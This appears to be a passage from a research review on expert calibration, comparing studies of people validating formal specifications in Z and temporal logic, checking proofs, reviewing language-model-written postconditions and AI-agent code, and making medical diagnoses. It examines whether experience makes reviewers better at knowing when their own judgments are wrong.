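| Novice | 43% |
| Proficient | 81% |
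| Expert | 82% |

Becoming proficient nearly doubles the chance of a right answer. Further expertise adds almost nothing, but that comparison is imprecise. If experts are right 82% of the time, proficient users could be right anywhere from about 64% to 91% of the time, given the model's standard error.

The kind of training may matter less than the time people spend using the notation. The experiments were part of Vinter's 1998 thesis, *Evaluating formal specifications*, which Siu and colleagues summarize as finding that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Siu and colleagues also cite a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students on a specification course did well at recognizing Z's symbols (89% correct) but worse on logical implications (79%) and on operations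 that the specification left incomplete (63%).

The mistakes in the Z experiments were also systematic. On one task in a small pilot study, all the experienced software engineers made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English, even though they knew the researchers were looking for reasoning errors. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team could miss such errors in peer review. A second reviewer helps only if they are likely to make different mistakes from the first.

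### Reading and writing temporal logic

Greenman and colleagues began studying linear temporal logic (LTL) after two of them attended a robot planning talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

They then tested students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers. All the researchers had met LTL before, and 22 worked in formal methods. The 57 students who took the 2021 survey got 23% wrong when translating formulas into English, compared with 15% for the researchers. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. A later class of 11 students, who explained their reasoning aloud, did about as well as the first class.

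The researchers' advantage in reading is uncertain. Each researcher answered only three reading questions, for 87 answers in all, and chance could produce a gap of eight percentage points between samples of this size. Their advantage in writing is more convincing, but part of it came from the wording of the questions. Eighteen of the students' wrong formulas were correct under another reasonable interpretation of the English. The team then clarified the wording for the researchers, who gave only one such answer. Counting these answers as correct would make the writing error rates about 41% for students and 26% for researchers.

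Many of the errors involved the operator U, for "until". The formula x U y means that y holds eventually and that x holds until then. Suppose that an engineer wants a robot to stay parked until its operator approves a move, and writes:

parked U approved

In everyday English, the robot could obey this instruction by staying parked forever if approval never came. In LTL, that run violates the formula because "approved" must eventually become true. The engineer meant to restrict only the robot, but the formula also requires the operator to give approval at some point. A checking tool would therefore report a violation by a robot that correctly kept waiting. Software that builds a controller from the formula would have to find a way to get approval or report that it could not. Half of the 2021 students missed this requirement of "until", as did nine of the 11 later students and two of the researchers.

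### A mistake that experts share

Another question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. Several people wrote:

F(red ∧ X(G(¬red)))

Here X means "in the next state", so the formula requires the red light to be on at some point and off from the next state onwards. A run in which the light is on, off, on, and then off forever satisfies the formula, because the third state meets this requirement, even though the light came on twice. People who write this formula seem to be thinking of the first time the light comes on, but a later time can also satisfy F.

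Four of the researchers' answers contained this kind of error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. The error is worrying for validation because the formula allows a run that its writer did not picture, and a reviewer who makes the same assumption will read the formula as "red comes on once" and approve it.

Two years later, some experts again got the same formula wrong. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. Each person received two of five writing questions, so about ten would have seen the one about the red light. Four made the mistake, and did so in both LTL and LTLf.

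The study also tested several groups of students:

| Group | Wrong descriptions of formulas | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had only a textbook to read | 48% | 66% |
| The same course after a lecture on LTL | 39% | 63% |
| Students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| Students on an LTLf course, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium researchers | 20% | 34% |

The researchers did not necessarily know less than the LTLf students. The paper warns against comparing the groups, because they answered different sets of questions. The researchers had 15 minutes for the survey at the symposium, and only 11 of the 24 said they knew LTLf in particular. The students had just had lectures on LTL and LTLf and had done homework on LTL. Still, the results resemble those for Z, where novices made many more mistakes than everyone else and the most experienced people had no clear advantage over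 those with moderate training. Recent practice may matter more than seniority, but none of these studies tested that.

### Whether broken rules are harder to spot

Siu and colleagues also looked for affirmation bias in the 2022 data on LTL, using questions that showed people a formula and a single trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except when the 11 later students judged traces that did not satisfy the formula. The 2021 students also seemed to find such traces harder than traces that satisfied the formula.

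This looks like affirmation bias, but the misunderstanding of "until" could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks that x U y allows y never to happen will accept traces that break the formula, even without a general tendency to say yes. Among the 11 students, this misunderstanding accounts for nine of the 14 wrong answers on traces that Greenman and colleagues classified. Separating the two explanations would require traces that break formulas with many different operators, including some operators that people tend to read too strictly.

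The difference matters for training. A teacher could perhaps correct a false belief about one operator in an afternoon, and the reviewer would then reject the traces they had accepted because of it. A general tendency to approve would affect every formula, including those the reviewer understands.

### How mathematicians judge proofs

Mathematicians have much more practice checking arguments than most users of Z or LTL have checking specifications. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians check arguments, starting with four short ones for the claim that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. In earlier research by Selden and Selden, undergraduates had at first done no better than chance on the same four arguments. All eight mathematicians agreed on two of them, and seven agreed on a third.

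They split over the remaining argument, which goes like this:

1. n² = 3x for some whole number x.
2. So n · n = 3x.
3. So 3 divides n.

The last step is true, but only because of a theorem that the argument does not mention: if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the numbers multiplied together. Five of the mathematicians judged the argument invalid, two judged it valid, and one would not decide. All eight had noticed that the theorem would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether a student on an introductory course could take it for granted.

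Reviewers of a specification could disagree in the same way. Two experts might both understand which behaviors it allows and still give different verdicts because they differ on what is acceptable, and more training in logic would not settle that disagreement.

Weber also recorded how the mathematicians checked each step, in these arguments and in up to four harder ones. They judged 225 statements and accepted 122 immediately. In 19 cases they accepted a general claim after trying examples, and in two of those they tried only one. Trying examples sensibly saves time, particularly for people who know which examples are likely to fail. But it can miss counterexamples, as can approving a specification after finding a few winning plans.

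The supposed author of a proof made a difference too. Four of the mathematicians said they were more likely to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. One said he would presume the steps in a colleague's proof were correct and work hard to justify each of them. An expert's tendency to approve proofs can therefore vary with the supposed author, and how often someone approves students' work may be a poor guide to how they will treat a colleague's.

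### The few studies that asked about confidence

Training and experience make people more accurate at these tasks, although experienced people still make some of the same mistakes as students. It is much harder to say whether they can tell which of their answers are wrong, because most of the researchers either did not measure confidence or did not report it. Vinter and colleagues report no confidence ratings for Z, and Weber says he did not ask the mathematicians whether they were certain.

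In 2021, Greenman and colleagues asked their students to rate their confidence in their answers, but they reported nothing about the ratings in the paper. The 57 students had 19 questions each, so there could be more than 1,000 scored answers to compare with the ratings. The survey of researchers used nearly the same prompts, so it may have collected ratings as well. The team has put the paper's data in a public archive. If the ratings are there, anyone could calculate whether people with training in LTL were more confident when they were right, without recruiting new participants.

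*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing confidence with correctness. The participants were 16 students who had spent seven weeks learning the B-method, another notation for specifying software. Each student wrote one specification unaided and then a different one with ChatGPT available. Average marks fell from 78% to 60% in the 2023 class and from 73% to 71% in the 2024 class. ChatGPT may not have caused the fall, since there was no control group and the second task may have been harder. The students also used versions of ChatGPT that are now long out of date.

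Afterwards, the students rated their confidence that the second specification was correct, and how much of that confidence they attributed to ChatGPT. Those who attributed little to it had generally written better specifications, but this could simply be because stronger students needed less help. Capozucca and colleagues compare the marks with how much of their confidence students attributed to ChatGPT, but not with how confident they were. Comparing marks with confidence would still show little about resolution, because each student gave only one confidence rating for a whole specification.

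Confidence can also respond to the right kind of evidence. In *LeanSide* (2026), students rated their confidence in proofs from 1 to 5 while using software that translates a proof into a formal language and checks it. When students doubted a proof, a message that the whole proof had passed did not immediately reassure them. Their confidence rose once they checked that the formal version of each step meant what they intended. This was sensible, since the software can mistranslate a step and still verify it. But the result does not show whether the more confident students were right more often.

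In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus and rate their confidence. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

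People who rejected the proof were more confident than people who accepted it, so the more confident group was right only if the proof was invalid. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity, so there is no agreed answer to score the ratings against. The difference in confidence may arise because people who reject a proof usually have a particular flaw in mind, while people who accept it have only failed to find one, which is a good reason to be less sure.

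The researchers then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds. They may have been stubborn, or they may have understood the objection and thought it did not matter in a proof at this level. Without an agreed standard, nobody can tell which. The capture-the-flag experiment had right answers and reported experts' confidence, so its 13 experts matter a great deal to the question of calibration, even though hundreds of trained people have taken part in studies of accuracy.

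## Experiments on programmers reviewing code and machine-written specifications

There is little evidence on formal-methods experts' confidence, so it helps to look at programmers, who routinely review code. Language models now write much of that code and some of its specifications. Two experiments from 2026 both scored programmers' verdicts and recorded their confidence. Neither compared people with and without formal-methods training, so they can show how general experience affects a reviewer's judgment but not what that training adds.

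### Judging a language model's assertions

The July 2026 experiment by Kaufman and Murali is the closer of the two to validating a specification. In it, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a condition is false. The assertions were postconditions, which state what must hold when a function finishes. A postcondition is a small formal specification, and these were written in ordinary Python, so the programmers didn't have to learn a new notation to read them.

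The participants were 18 to 42 years old. Two-thirds were professional developers, and most had one to ten years of programming experience. Each problem showed a function, an English description of it and a postcondition from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, sometimes with a comment explaining the postcondition. The programmers assumed that the function was right and decided whether the postcondition described it correctly. They also rated how fully it described the function, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

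One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition goes through the first input, keeps every value that is also in the second input and occurs exactly once in the result, and raises an error if the values it kept don't match the result. If the inputs are [3, 3, 5] and [3, 8], the function correctly returns [3], but the postcondition keeps both 3s from the first input and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who judged this postcondition saw that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who judged the correct one accepted it.

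Across all 26 functions, the programmers were right 74% of the time on correct postconditions and 49% of the time on incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about −0.33. They therefore distinguished correct postconditions from incorrect ones only weakly and leaned towards approval. If half the postconditions in a batch are correct, approval by one of these programmers raises the chance that a postcondition is correct from 50% to 59%.

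Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether people accepted or rejected a postcondition, and whether or not it was correct. The programmers' confidence therefore had almost no resolution. The capture-the-flag result for experts could have been due to chance, since it came from only 13 people, but this analysis covered 719 judgments. The ratings don't measure exactly how overconfident the programmers were, but 4 out of 5 is high for people who were right about 61% of the time.

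Participants' confidence depended more on whether they saw a vague comment than on whether they answered correctly. When the comment left out one of the postcondition's requirements, average confidence was 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment (p = 0.005). Accuracy was 54% with these comments and 63% with none. The drop in accuracy is less certain than the rise in confidence, because it was significant only in a comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037), and Kaufman and Murali did not correct for multiple comparisons. Exact comments did not significantly help, as English translations had not helped in capture the flag.

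An incorrect postcondition in this experiment is too strict, since it raises an error on at least one right answer. The dangerous specifications in capture the flag had the opposite fault, which was that they permitted too much. The programmers' ratings of completeness are a closer test of whether people notice that fault. For correct postconditions, these ratings rose with the number of deliberately introduced bugs that the postcondition could catch (ρ = 0.18). Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers understand completeness intuitively, but any such understanding is weak, because a correlation of this size accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks.

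General programming experience, Python expertise and practice at writing assertions did not detectably predict accuracy. Practice at writing assertions was the experiment's closest measure of formal-methods training. The participants' average age was 27, so the sample may also have included too few veteran programmers to show the effect of a long career.

### Defects that pass the tests

Reviewers of real code can run it as well as read it, which should make faults easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills an AI agent to write code for six programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a blatant fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that passed them.

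The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on inputs of their own and question the agent. When they were satisfied, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. The researchers had planted these silent defects:

| Task | Silent defect | Caught and fixed | Average confidence |
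|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | Merges two classes when one starts as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Lists each person in only one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a person's first-listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
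| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to do so. Average confidence was higher on the class schedule task, where 11 of 12 people submitted faulty code, than on the tags task, where half succeeded.

After the first round, participants saw the results of their three solutions. In the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, and the improvement remained significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. Average confidence on these tasks changed little, from 4.17 to 4.09, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that it had become better calibrated. The gap between confidence and success narrowed only because participants found more defects. Those who missed a defect in the second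 round still rated their confidence at 3.94 on average.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the silent defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 when they had fixed it and 3.49 when they had not. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed (p = 0.014). People may be better at reporting how much checking they did than at judging whether it was enough. However, the rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a manager would need several from each reviewer to learn much from any of them.

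### Whether experienced reviewers find more

Self-rated Python skill did predict success at finding silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the correlation of 0.34 has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.60. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

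The less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident. If confidence is about the same at every skill level, the most skilled people are the least overconfident because they are right more often. The opposite happened in capture the flag, where people familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate but far more confident.

Kaufman and Murali also asked about Python expertise and found no such advantage, which might be because the tasks differed. People looking for a silent defect could invent a revealing input, run the code and look at the result, and skilled programmers are presumably better at this. People judging postconditions mostly had to work out the consequences in their heads. Validating a specification by eye is more like judging postconditions, while checking it with a model checker, as a formal-methods expert can, is closer to running code to find a defect.

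In a security experiment, developers with more years of experience were also not necessarily more accurate. Researchers hired 30 web developers to search by hand for vulnerabilities in a small web application that had seven known ones, and nobody found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some may therefore have found more because they were more willing to report anything suspicious, not because they were better at telling real vulnerabilities from false ones.

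The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. A later online experiment gave 146 people, most of them developers, code with an input validation flaw. Although 105 of them had at least three years of professional experience, many missed the flaw even after the researchers prompted them to look again. Whether people found it was related to how often they reviewed code and how much they thought about security while programming. This supports the suggestion by Siu's team that experience in breaking rules could help a reviewer more than experience in writing them.

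### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Experienced developers can also be wrong about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI tools.

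Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. With so few developers the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, their belief afterwards would be off by 22 percentage points. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

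Becker and colleagues asked developers for estimates but not how sure they were, so the trial measures bias rather than calibration in the strict sense. It still provides evidence about the effect of experience. The developers completed an average of about 15 tasks each and recorded how long every one took, yet their estimate of how much AI reduced their task time fell only from 24% to 20%.

The slowdown is probably out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial appeared to be 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers both estimates weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and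 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason.

The newer data also suggest that developers' forecasts have some value. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% on all tasks. If that holds up, developers had some idea of where AI would help, which people can have even when they are badly wrong about its average effect.

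### Stopping when the code looks right

These results may arise because reviewers stop checking once the code or specification looks plausible. This would explain both the missed faults and the flat confidence, since people who stop when they run out of doubts will feel sure whether or not a fault remains.

Kaufman and Murali's figures for individual functions fit this well. They published results for five functions, the three on which accuracy differed most between the correct and incorrect postconditions and the two on which it differed least. Restated as the share of programmers who accepted each version, the results are:

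| Function | Accepted the correct version | Accepted the incorrect version |
|---|---|---|
| common | 92% | 90% |
| has_close_elements | 77% | 82% |
| match_parens | 18% | 18% |
| choose_num | 61% | 40% |
| any_int | 82% | 25% |

For the first three functions, which version people saw made almost no difference. They accepted both postconditions for "common" and rejected both for "match_parens". A fixed habit of saying yes cannot explain the rejections. It seems that people judged postconditions by how plausible they looked, and that plausibility had little to do with correctness. Three of these functions are extreme cases, and each percentage probably comes from about a dozen people, so the pattern will be weaker in general.

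People did much better on "any_int", where they could compare the postcondition with the English description one clause at a time. The incorrect version left out the requirement that the numbers be whole, and a reader checking each clause would notice the omission. This kind of check would not reveal a fault that only appears when several clauses interact. The robot specification that stopped requiring a safe distance at step 20 is an intermediate case, because a reader can see the mismatch between 20 and 30 but still has to work out whether it matters.

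Kaufman and Murali also asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and seven of those were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. One participant who was not certain about a postcondition approved it anyway, explaining, "I can't think of how I'm not right." When programmers thought a postcondition was wrong, they usually worked through an example on which it failed, but in most of these cases they already suspected it was wrong. Few looked for such an example when the postcondition seemed fine.

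In the main experiment, programmers who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123.0 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.1. The extra 26 seconds may have come after programmers suspected a fault, while they confirmed it, so the difference doesn't show that taking longer would have helped others catch it. Timing reviewers would also do little to expose bad approvals, since people took 103.4 seconds to accept a correct postcondition, only about six seconds longer than to accept an incorrect one.

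The same caution applies to *Looks Fine to Me*. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes repairing the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they traced what each person did before handing over the code. The 43 failures break down like this:

- In 6, the person ran only the compulsory checks.
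- In 23, the person did something more but kept it generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work.
- In 5, the person tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5, the person produced output that exposed the defect and did not recognize it.
- In 4, the person recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it.

The first two groups account for 29 of the 43 failures, about two-thirds, and fit the explanation. The other 14 people had gone beyond surface checks and failed for different reasons. Asking everyone to check for longer would have done little to help the five who had the evidence on their screens.

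A visible failure seemed to make people more suspicious, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a blatant fault, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is a hint at most.

Developers describe the same habit in their own work. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. Those who said they more often accepted AI-written code because it "looks right" also reported accepting buggy code more often (ρ = 0.66), and those who said they read code carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (ρ = −0.53). Because the developers rated themselves on both questions, a general tendency to be hard on oneself could partly explain these correlations. But developers who never read the code may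 not find out about many of its bugs, which would make the true relationship stronger than the survey suggests.

### Experience without feedback

Plausibility explains why reviewers miss faults and feel sure, but not why years of practice so often fail to correct these problems. Perhaps reviewers become familiar with code through practice without learning what they have missed. A reviewer who wrongly rejects good code will probably hear about it from the programmer who wrote it, but one who wrongly approves bad code hears nothing unless the code fails, and by then may have forgotten the review.

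If this is right, confidence should grow with experience even when the quality of checking does not. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) found a similar pattern in 506 accounts from researchers who write code. More experienced people were more confident in their ability to evaluate an AI tool's output (r = 0.17), but they did not report more checks or different ones. Confidence was also unrelated to the number of checks (r = 0.05). It was more closely related to trust in the tool (r = 0.33) and to people's confidence that they could do the task alone (r = 0.30).

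These are modest correlations from self-reports, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's evaluation was right. An experienced person who writes "I ran it" may notice more in the output than a beginner who writes the same words, in which case the extra confidence could be deserved.

Developers in the METR trial lacked feedback on how much AI changed their speed. Each did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and could not tell from the recorded time how long the task would have taken the other way. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff had learned from the earlier trial and corrected their estimates. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the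 work they do, and nobody has measured how much it actually increased the value of the respondents' work.

Other results count against a simple form of the explanation. Latif and colleagues found that about one in ten developers with up to seven years of experience said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly, compared with half of those with eight years or more. Developers also get some feedback on their mistakes, since 99.1% of the sample had accepted AI-written code and later discovered a subtle bug in it. But this feedback probably comes too late and too rarely for them to learn which of their confident approvals to doubt.

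In the second round of *Looks Fine to Me*, reviewers became more accurate after seeing their first-round results, but those who missed a defect stayed nearly as confident as before. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that a lack of feedback is the whole problem, because feedback should also have made people less sure when they were wrong. One set of results on three tasks may be too little to change anyone's sense of how reliable they are, and forecasters who improve with feedback usually get far more of it. Everyone saw their results, so the gain in accuracy could also have come from practice. Separating the effect of feedback from that of practice would require showing the results to only a random half of the reviewers.

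## Studies of doctors' confidence in their diagnoses

Doctors get more feedback on their mistakes than programmers who review code do. A patient recovers or gets worse, a biopsy result comes back, or a pathologist finds the cause of death. Researchers can also give doctors cases with known diagnoses and compare their confidence with their accuracy. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviews 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students rated their confidence in a diagnosis. Only 33 analyzed calibration. Confidence often didn't match accuracy, and calibration improved with experience in some studies but not in others.

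### Students, residents and faculty on the same cases

In an experiment published in 2005, Charles Friedman and colleagues compared 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Each person diagnosed nine cases from a set of 36. The cases were difficult, and according to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), the descriptions often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. Participants rated from 1 to 4 whether they would ask for help, and the researchers used this rating as a measure of confidence.

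Faculty were right in 50% of cases and residents in 44%. The overall figure was 40%, so students must have been right in about a quarter. The researchers then counted how often confidence and correctness matched, meaning that a person was confident and right or doubtful and wrong. Students had the highest rate of matches, at 78% of cases, compared with 64% for faculty and 63% for residents.

Friedman explained that the cases were far too hard for the students, and that the students realized it. A student who doubted every diagnosis would have scored about 75%, so the students' 78% was only slightly better than that. Another analysis of the same experiment did not show that faculty had better insight. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for students, 0.10 for faculty and 0.04 for residents, and the student and faculty figures are too close to rank one group above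 the other.

The published percentages also allow a rough calculation of how useful the doctors' confidence was:

| | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when right | 50% | 54% |
| Confident when wrong | 27% | 25% |
| Right when confident | 59% | 68% |
| Right when doubtful | 35% | 38% |

Knowing that a faculty member was confident would therefore raise a manager's estimate of the chance that the diagnosis was correct from 50% to 68%. That makes the faculty's confidence much more informative than that of the programmers who judged postconditions, which was barely related to their accuracy, though about a third of the faculty's confident diagnoses were wrong. Both groups of doctors were more often doubtful when right than confident when wrong. Some of that apparent underconfidence may be prudence, because a doctor who is fairly sure of a diagnosis may still want a second opinion.

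### The hard–easy effect

In a later experiment, 118 American internists diagnosed two easier and two harder cases, each revealed in stages from the patient's history to the test results. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 7.2 means 72% sure, they were overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could have kept them from finding their mistakes.

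Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and on easy questions it can turn into underconfidence. This happens whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. For example, someone who is always 75% sure will be underconfident by 15 points on questions they get right 90% of the time, and overconfident by 25 points on questions they get right 50% of the time.

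The choice of cases therefore partly determines how overconfident people look. The internists' experiment had only two hard cases, and almost everyone got them wrong. Real patients with such misleading symptoms may be rare.

The effect also complicates comparisons between experts and novices. The same test will usually be easier for the experts, so they will look less overconfident even if their confidence is no more sensitive to their mistakes than the novices' is. If the test is far too hard for the novices, they may notice that they are guessing and look better calibrated than the experts. A fair comparison needs cases that both groups can sometimes solve, preferably of varying difficulty so that researchers can compare the groups at similar levels of accuracy.

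Capture the flag was a hard test, with an average score of 45%, so some overconfidence was likely in any group. But its difficulty does not explain why the people familiar with formal methods seemed so much more confident than the others. They judged cases from the same set as the others and scored only slightly better.

Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, tried to make the comparison fairer by using general cases that students could also solve. Forty-three second-year medical students and 42 specialists with an average of 12 years' clinical experience each diagnosed six cases. The specialists scored 0.91 out of 1 for accuracy and the students 0.66. The researchers converted confidence to the same scale and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy on each case, so 0 meant perfect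 calibration. The average gap was 0.19 for specialists and 0.39 for students, and the researchers concluded that specialists were better calibrated.

This measure strongly favors whoever is more accurate. If specialists had claimed high confidence in every case, their average gap would have been 0.09 (1 − 0.91) instead of 0.19. The students' gap would have been 0.34, also smaller than their actual gap. The specialists' advantage in calibration (0.20) was no larger than their advantage in accuracy (0.25). Specialists made fewer mistakes, but the experiment does not show that they were better at recognizing the ones they made.

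In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, students, residents and board-certified doctors matched images to diagnoses and rated their certainty from 33% to 100%. The students were the least accurate but were not significantly less confident than the residents, so they were the most overconfident group. The board-certified doctors were not significantly more accurate than the residents. As with Z and temporal logic, the clearest benefit came from moving beyond the beginner stage.

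### Whether doctors know which diagnoses are wrong

Overconfidence depends so much on the choice of cases that resolution is often more informative. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*. They gave 52 French doctors 60 descriptions of patients with headaches, half of whom needed urgent investigation. For each patient, the doctors chose "urgent" or "non-urgent" and marked their confidence on a line from a random guess (50%) to complete certainty (100%). Both ends of the line have a fixed meaning, which avoids the main problem with the five-point scales in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments.

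The doctors were right 78.6% of the time but 87.5% confident on average, so they were overconfident by about nine points. They were significantly more confident when they were right, but typically by only four points. Lakhlifi and colleagues also measured how well the doctors' confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones, and divided that by how well it could have done so given the doctors' ability to tell urgent cases from non-urgent ones. The ratio was about 0.6, where 1 would be ideal.

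A hospital would worry most about urgent cases that a doctor judged non-urgent. Doctors' confidence in these decisions averaged 84.2%, compared with 87.7% when "non-urgent" was correct. The difference is real but too small for a hospital to rely on when choosing which decisions to check.

This experiment also showed the hard–easy effect. Median accuracy was 58% when a description contained only one warning sign and about 87% when it contained none or several, but average confidence did not differ detectably.

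Lakhlifi and colleagues found no significant effect of seniority on resolution, but they acknowledge that the experiment had limited power to detect one. Only 11 of the 52 doctors had 16 or more years of experience. Specialty had a clearer effect, mainly on how readily doctors called a case urgent. Neurologists missed an average of 4.3 of the 30 urgent cases, compared with 10.6 for general practitioners, but they also raised more false alarms (6.8 compared with 2.8). The specialties did not differ significantly in their ability to tell urgent cases from non-urgent ones. Much of the apparent expertise at catching dangerous cases may therefore be a lower threshold for raising the alarm, which an organization could ask any reviewer to adopt.

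At the end, the doctors estimated how many cases they had got right. The paper reports that they underestimated their scores by about ten points, but its figures conflict. At least three-quarters of the doctors estimated 83.3% or more, while three-quarters scored 83.3% or less, so at least half of them did not underestimate.

Other studies have found stronger resolution. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 113 residents were more confident in correct diagnoses than in incorrect ones (t = 8.75). Dividing t by √113, as in the earlier capture-the-flag calculation, gives an effect size of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the people less familiar with formal methods.

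*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* reports on 206 residents who answered 13 questions and said whether they were confident in each answer. They were right 91% of the time when confident and 63% when not. Overall, they got 81% right but were confident in only 64% of their answers, which the paper calls underconfidence. The gap may come partly from the yes-or-no scale, since an answer that someone is 60% sure of counts as no confidence. Still, half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer. The questions were about established rules, though, and people may find it easier to tell whether they remember a rule than whether a diagnosis fits a patient.

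### Confident diagnoses at autopsy

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, including examining the patient and deciding which tests to order. Autopsies provide a check on real diagnoses. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, reviewed the records of 126 patients who had died in an intensive care unit in 1998 and 1999. They sorted the diagnoses into three levels of certainty and compared them with the autopsy findings. A meeting abstract on the same patients, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), gives the full results:

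| Certainty before death | Fully correct | Error that probably did not affect treatment | Fatal but potentially treatable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 31.0% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

Podbregar and colleagues concluded that no level of certainty could predict the autopsy findings. The rates of the worst errors were nearly the same across levels of certainty, but there were only 12 such errors, enough to detect only a very large difference.

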